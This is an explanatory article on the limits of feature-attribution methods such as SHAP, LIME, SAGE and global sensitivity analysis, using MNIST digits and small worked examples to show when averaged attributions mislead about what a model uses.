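The signed mean of SHAP values answers this question exactly, relative to its baseline, because it is the Shapley value for the average score. But people often want to know whether more ink at a pixel would raise the score, and the signed mean doesn't show that. Suppose two models look at only one pixel, and their scores follow straight lines between these points:

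| Ink at the pixel | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's score | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Model B's score | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

With a blank baseline, an image with ink of 0.5 gets a SHAP value of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 from both models. Yet a little more ink would raise model A's score and lower model B's. Averaging the SHAP values doesn't reveal this difference. If the ink in the sevens is spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, the signed mean and the mean absolute value are 0.3 for both models. A scatter plot of each image's SHAP value against its ink would reveal it, since the points would slope upwards for A and downwards for B.

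In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that this problem affects every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete, or locally accurate, if its attributions sum to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own.

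The proof starts with any two ways a model might behave near an image, such as its output rising or falling as ink is added. It then constructs two models that behave in those ways but give the feature the same attribution. It does this by adjusting each model's output away from the image, where the baseline lies, until the attributions match. Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell the two models apart, so no rule for guessing the behaviour from the attribution can do better than chance across all the models in a flexible class such as neural networks.

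This is a worst case, and the methods might do better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including MNIST. For 20 test examples per network, they checked whether the attributions showed which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. On the three image datasets, every method they tried, including LIME and plain gradients, performed close to random guessing. On the tabular datasets, gradients and LIME sometimes did much better than chance, while SHAP was near chance in almost all experiments.

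The image test was demanding because it changed one pixel at a time, by up to a tenth of its range. Such a change barely affects most networks, so the result is weak evidence about whether attributions can identify a whole stroke that matters. It is still good evidence against treating a single red pixel as a reason to add ink there.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from much simpler models. It proves that attributions to single features can fail even when the model has only one group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups can succeed. This is another reason to score named parts of an image instead of pixels.

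### Does a class map show what the model uses for that class?

A class map can also give credit to pixels that the model never uses for that class. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, illustrate the problem with a model that switches between two formulas:

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}a_1x_1+a_2x_2 & \text{if } x_6\le 0\\ a_3x_3+a_4x_4 & \text{if } x_6>0\end{cases}$$

For an input with $x_6\le 0$, the model uses only features 1 and 2. Features 3 and 4 still get SHAP values, even if all the features are independent and the calculation is exact. In half of the possible orders, feature 3 comes before feature 6, so the method doesn't yet know which formula applies and averages over both. The SHAP value of feature 3 is therefore

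$$\phi_3=\tfrac12\,P(X_6>0)\,a_3\,\big(x_3-\mathbb{E}[X_3]\big)$$

Suppose a digit classifier works this way, and feature 6 records whether the digit has a closed loop. Sevens have no loop, so the classifier never uses pixel 3 for a seven. Suppose also that $a_3$ is 1, half of the background images have a loop, and sevens have 0.4 more ink than average at pixel 3. The class map for seven then gives pixel 3 a value of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1.

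That value correctly describes what moves the output relative to the background, but it doesn't describe how the model treats sevens. If the background contained only digits without loops, the value would be zero.

Amoukou and Brunel go further and say that local Shapley values can credit features that are irrelevant both locally and globally. Their theorem supports a narrower claim, because they count a feature as globally important only if it helps decide which formula applies. Feature 3 doesn't help decide that, but the model uses it for other inputs. By the same theorem, if the features are independent, a feature that appears in no formula or switching rule gets a Shapley value of exactly zero.

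The paper that proposes R-LOCO shows that LIME also performs poorly on this model. R-LOCO instead leaves out one feature at a time, trains a new model without it, and records how much worse each prediction becomes. It then groups inputs with similar results and reports the average for each group. For MNIST this would require training 784 extra networks, one per pixel, and most of them would probably do about as well as the original because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information.

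### Does the model ignore a feature?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that a model can depend on a feature whose mean absolute SHAP value is zero. In their example, all the data lie on a ring in a plane, with one feature on each axis. The first feature has a SHAP value of zero at every point on the ring, even though the model's output there depends on it.

A smaller example shows how this can happen. Each of two features can be low, middle or high. The data contain only the four combinations without brackets, all equally common. The numbers are the model's scores:

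| | Feature 1 low | Feature 1 middle | Feature 1 high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 2 high | (0.8) | 0.5 | (0.2) |
| Feature 2 middle | 0.4 | (0.5) | 0.6 |
| Feature 2 low | (0.8) | 0.5 | (0.2) |

Take the input that scores 0.6. The average score over the data is 0.5. There are two orders in which to reveal the features:

- If feature 1 comes first, SHAP fills in feature 2 from the data. It is "middle" half of the time, which gives 0.6, and "high" or "low" otherwise, which gives 0.2. The average is 0.4, so feature 1 has lowered the score by 0.1.
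- If feature 2 comes first, the average over the possible values of feature 1 is 0.5. Revealing feature 1 then raises the score to 0.6, an increase of 0.1.

The two changes cancel, so feature 1 gets a SHAP value of zero. The same happens for the other three inputs. Feature 2 gets all the credit, with 0.1 for the input that scores 0.6 and −0.1 for the one that scores 0.4. This is the reverse of the pattern in the four real inputs, where feature 1 alone determines the score and feature 2 is "middle" for both the highest and the lowest score.

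The cancellation depends on the bracketed scores. The marginal value function uses these scores even though they belong to combinations that never occur. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to choose scores for their ring that would make the SHAP values cancel. Their example proves that a feature can score zero even when the model uses it, but it doesn't show that this is common in trained networks.

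They solve this by looking at SHAP values for every combination of the values that the features take individually, which they call the extended support. In the small example, this is all nine cells. They prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere on the extended support if and only if the model ignores that feature there. In the top-right cell, for instance, feature 1 has a SHAP value of −0.2, which shows that the model uses it.

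One can get such combinations by taking a data table with a row for each example and a column for each feature, shuffling each column separately, and running SHAP on the result. In the small example, this raises feature 1's mean absolute SHAP value from 0 to 0.05.

There is also a guarantee for scores that are small but not zero. If the model's output lies between 0 and 1, there are d features, and a feature's mean absolute SHAP value on the shuffled data is at most ε, then some function g that ignores the feature satisfies

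$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X^*)-g(X^*))^2\big]<d^2\varepsilon$$

where X* is a shuffled example. A version of the theorem covers KernelSHAP directly, even if its estimates of the SHAP values are poor, with an extra term for sampling error.

### What shuffling does to images

Shuffling works much less well for images. Each pixel of a shuffled MNIST image comes from a different digit, so the strokes disappear and leave random specks, denser in the middle than at the edges. The shuffled images still average to exactly the average digit, but none of them looks like a digit. The SHAP values then describe how the network responds to noise that was not in its training data.

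The guarantee has the same problem, because it limits the average error on noise. If 100 pixels each have ink in half of the images, shuffling produces any particular pattern of those pixels with probability 1 in 2^100. Real digits therefore contribute almost nothing to the average, and g could be wrong about all of them while the guarantee still held. The theorem about values of exactly zero covers real digits, since they belong to the extended support, but using it would require checking every possible combination of pixel values.

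The factor d² is also large for images. With 784 pixels, it is 614,656. A function that always outputs 0.5 never has a squared error above 0.25, so the guarantee is informative only if ε is below about 0.0000004. Sampling noise in KernelSHAP can be thousands of times larger. With twelve named parts instead of pixels, the threshold would be about 0.0017, which is more realistic.

A pixel's low score on shuffled images is at least evidence that the network doesn't respond to that pixel in noise, but a high score doesn't show that the pixel matters for real digits.

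### Testing the feature directly

The simplest way to test whether a model ignores a pixel is to replace that pixel's value in each test image with the value from another image, leave the other pixels unchanged and run the model again. If any output changes, the model doesn't ignore the pixel. In the small example, changing feature 1 from high to low moves the score from 0.6 to 0.4.

Altering each of MNIST's 784 pixels once, one at a time, in all 10,000 test images takes 7.84 million model runs. KernelSHAP's default settings would take about 36 million with a single baseline image. The altered images are more realistic than shuffled ones because only one pixel has changed.

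If the output never changes, the test is inconclusive, because some untried value might change it. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs are enough if there is a limit on how fast the output can change. Let L be the most it can change per unit of the feature, and let δ be the largest change to the feature one cares about. If some such change moves the output by at least ε, the probability that n random tries detect it is at least

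$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five tries are enough to detect the dependence more than 90% of the time. But the number of tries needed rises exponentially with the number of pixels changed together, and is roughly 20,000 for a watermark of ten pixels.

The distinction also matters outside image recognition. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials in which researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The conclusion may have been true, but the Shapley values alone couldn't establish it.

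### What does the model need for its accuracy?

A feature can strongly affect a model's output without making it more accurate. SAGE, the global method from Covert and colleagues, therefore measures how much each feature reduces the model's error. Its value function is

$$v(S)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f_S(X_S),\,Y\big)\big]$$

Here $f_S$ is the model's average prediction given only the features in S, Y is the correct answer, and ℓ is the loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is. SAGE applies Shapley's formula to this value function. The scores sum to the loss with no features known minus the loss with all of them known.

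SAGE is an average of local explanations. For each image, one can compute Shapley values that explain the loss instead of the score for "seven". Because Shapley values are linear, their signed mean over the dataset is the SAGE score. Negative values mean that a feature made a prediction worse, so positive and negative values should cancel. If a pixel helps with half of the images and does equal harm with the other half, the model gains nothing from it overall.

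As with a class map, one random pixel order per image is enough, but each step has to average the model's predictions over several background images before computing the loss.

A small example shows how the measures differ. The correct answer is 0 or 1, equally often. Feature A always points to the correct answer, and feature B is a coin flip. The model starts at 0.5, then adds or subtracts 0.3 depending on A and 0.2 depending on B. The loss is the squared error. The table also includes permutation importance, which is the rise in the loss after one shuffles a single feature between examples:

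| Feature | Mean absolute SHAP value | SAGE | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (always right) | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| B (coin flip) | 0.20 | −0.04 | 0 |

The usual SHAP ranking makes B two-thirds as important as A because B moves the output two-thirds as much. But B only makes the predictions worse, as its negative SAGE score shows. Permutation importance gives B a score of zero because shuffling B replaces one coin flip with another.

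Permutation importance also differs from SAGE in that it shuffles one feature while leaving the others intact, so a pixel may score near zero when its neighbours supply the same information. SAGE also counts cases where the neighbours are hidden, so it can credit both the pixel and its neighbours.

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) criticises SAGE for failing what it calls the minimal axiom for an importance measure. A related score, the surplus, is the increase in the loss when only one feature is missing, and it meets the axiom under certain assumptions. If two pixels are always identical, both have a surplus of zero, because either one is enough. Zero is the right score for someone who wants to drop one pixel, but dropping both would be a mistake.

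The same paper distinguishes the original, conditional form of SAGE, which fills in missing features to fit the known ones, from a marginal form that is faster to compute. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) studies a conditional version that measures how well the features predict the model's own output instead of the correct answer:

$$V(S)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-v(S;X))^2\big]$$

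Here v(S; X) is the expected output given the features in S. A feature's score is never negative, and it is zero only if learning the feature never changes the expected output, whichever other features are already known. A score of zero therefore does show that the model's output on real data can be worked out without the feature. In the nine-cell example, feature 1 gets 0.005 and feature 2 gets zero, the reverse of the SHAP result.

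When scores are based on conditional expectations, a feature the model ignores can score above zero if it is correlated with one the model uses. Entropic variable projection has the same drawback. Conditional expectations are also difficult to compute for 784 pixels.

### Global sensitivity analysis on MNIST

Engineers had methods for ranking a model's inputs long before SHAP, under the name of global sensitivity analysis. Sadeghi and Matwin (2024), in *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a Comparative Case Study*, tested six of them on a network that classified 99% of MNIST digits correctly. Two did best:

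- The Sobol method divides up the variance of the model's output. A pixel's total index is the share of the variance that involves the pixel, either alone or in combination with others.
- The Morris method picks a random input, changes one pixel by a fixed step and records how much the output changes per unit of ink. It repeats this from different starting points. The average size of the changes, μ*, measures importance. Their standard deviation, σ, is high if the effect depends on the other pixels or isn't a straight line.

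The original Morris score was a signed mean. Later researchers replaced it with μ*, the mean of the absolute changes, because positive and negative changes could cancel. People averaging SHAP values face the same choice between signed and absolute values.

Sadeghi and Matwin ranked the pixels by each method and measured accuracy using only the top or bottom part of the ranking. A good ranking should give high accuracy with the top pixels and low accuracy with the bottom ones. The Sobol total index and both Morris scores showed the largest gaps between the two. Accuracy was below 80% with the top 84 pixels and below 60% with the bottom 84. Morris did best with the top 84. With the top 684, all the methods gave nearly the same accuracy, probably because the pixels left out were mostly blank margin.

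The Morris method also takes little compute. It used 50 samples, which means 50 × 785 = 39,250 runs of the network if each sample is one pass through all the pixels. KernelSHAP's default settings use about as many runs to explain 11 images.

However, the study didn't include averaged LIME or SHAP values, so it doesn't show whether they would have ranked the pixels better or worse. Sobol's method also assumes the inputs are independent. If the pixels vary independently, the network receives the same kind of noise as after shuffling, and a ranking based on noise may not suit real digits. The accuracy test partly addresses this concern because it uses real test images.

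### What holds for every input?

Averaged local explanations can't answer questions that allow no exceptions, such as which features determine a model's decision for every possible input, so that the other features can never change it. One exception among a million inputs hardly affects an average.

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, study such questions for models with two classes and features that are either 0 or 1. Many of their results also apply to features with a wider range of values. Their explanations are sets of features with a logical guarantee, not scores like those from LIME or SHAP:

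- A local sufficient reason is a set of features that guarantees the prediction for one input. As long as they keep their values, nothing else can change the prediction.
- A global sufficient reason is a set of features that is sufficient for every input.
- A local contrastive reason is a set of features that one could change to get a different prediction for one input.

Suppose a model answers "yes" if at least two of three pixels have ink. For an image with ink in all three, any two pixels are a sufficient reason, so there are three equally small explanations. But the only global sufficient reason is the set of all three pixels, because the answer depends on each pixel when exactly one of the other two has ink.

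Bassan and colleagues describe a duality between local and global explanations, in which every global sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every local contrastive reason. Otherwise, the prediction could change while every feature in the global reason stayed fixed, so that reason would not be sufficient. The smallest global sufficient reason is therefore a minimum hitting set, meaning the smallest set of features that overlaps with every local contrastive reason.

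In their example, the contrastive reasons are {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}, and {2, 4} overlaps with all three, as do {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {2, 6}. The example only illustrates the idea of a hitting set, because Bassan and colleagues prove that a real model has only one minimal global sufficient reason, which contains exactly the features that can change the prediction on their own for at least one input.

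This gives a precise way to combine local explanations into a global one, but unlike averaging, it covers every possible input instead of a sample, and a single input is enough to include a feature. For MNIST, the answer is strict but probably not very useful, because the possible inputs include every pattern of noise, and nearly every pixel is likely to change the network's decision for at least one of them.

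### Is the global explanation harder to find?

One might expect a guarantee for every input to be harder to find than a guarantee for one input. Bassan and colleagues show that this depends on the type of model. The table gives the difficulty of finding the smallest sufficient reason:

| Model | For one input | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Fast |
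| Neural network | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |

"Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Researchers know of no fast algorithm for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems, and most believe that none exists and that Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems are harder still.

For a linear classifier and one input, the weights determine how much each feature contributes, so one can add features in order of contribution until the rest can no longer change the prediction. Across all inputs, the contributions vary, and checking whether some combination of the remaining features could change the prediction is as hard as deciding whether a set of numbers contains a subset with a given sum (the subset-sum problem).

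For neural networks and decision trees, finding the smallest set of features that determines every prediction is easier than finding the smallest set that determines the prediction for one input. The whole model has only one minimal set, which one can find by trying to remove each feature in turn, in any order, and leaving it out if the remaining features still determine every prediction. For one input, the number of minimal sets can grow exponentially with the number of features, and finding the smallest may mean searching through many of them.

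For MNIST, the global search would take 784 checks. For a neural network, each check is a coNP-complete problem, though verification tools, which prove properties of networks, can sometimes solve such problems.

These results don't imply that averaging LIME or SHAP is easier or harder than explaining one image. Bassan and colleagues also study a weaker question that is closer to an average, namely what share of predictions stays the same when a set of features is fixed and the others vary. Computing this share exactly is equally hard for one input and for all inputs in each type of model they study. But 10,000 random samples can estimate it with a standard error of at most 0.5 percentage points.

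### Are averages useful as a first look?

People who use SHAP averages can reply that they don't treat them as proof. Bhattacharjee and colleagues collected examples from scientific papers on subjects such as drinking water and invasive trees. Most of these focused on the features with the highest averages. The scientists often mentioned that they could use the averages to remove features, but they were careful about this and mainly used them to choose features for further study.

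This is a reasonable defence for features with high scores. If a bright spot on a class map is misleading, a follow-up test can reveal it. For example, a researcher can replace that part of each seven with the same part of another digit and see whether the model's accuracy falls. The defence is weaker for features with low scores, because researchers are unlikely to test them. In the example with nine cells, a researcher who followed up only the top-ranked feature would study feature 2 and miss feature 1, which determines every real prediction.

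The risk is smaller if the features are nearly independent, because the data then contain most of the combinations that SHAP uses. If the data cover every combination, a SHAP value of zero at every data point shows that the model ignores the feature. Some tabular datasets come close to covering every combination, but image datasets don't.

The choice of method can also affect which features make the shortlist. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means identical rankings). They argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions, which researchers should report along with the ranking. They also warn against treating attributions as causes. If rainfall has a high average attribution in a model of tree growth, the model's predictions vary with rainfall,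 but more rain wouldn't necessarily make the trees grow.
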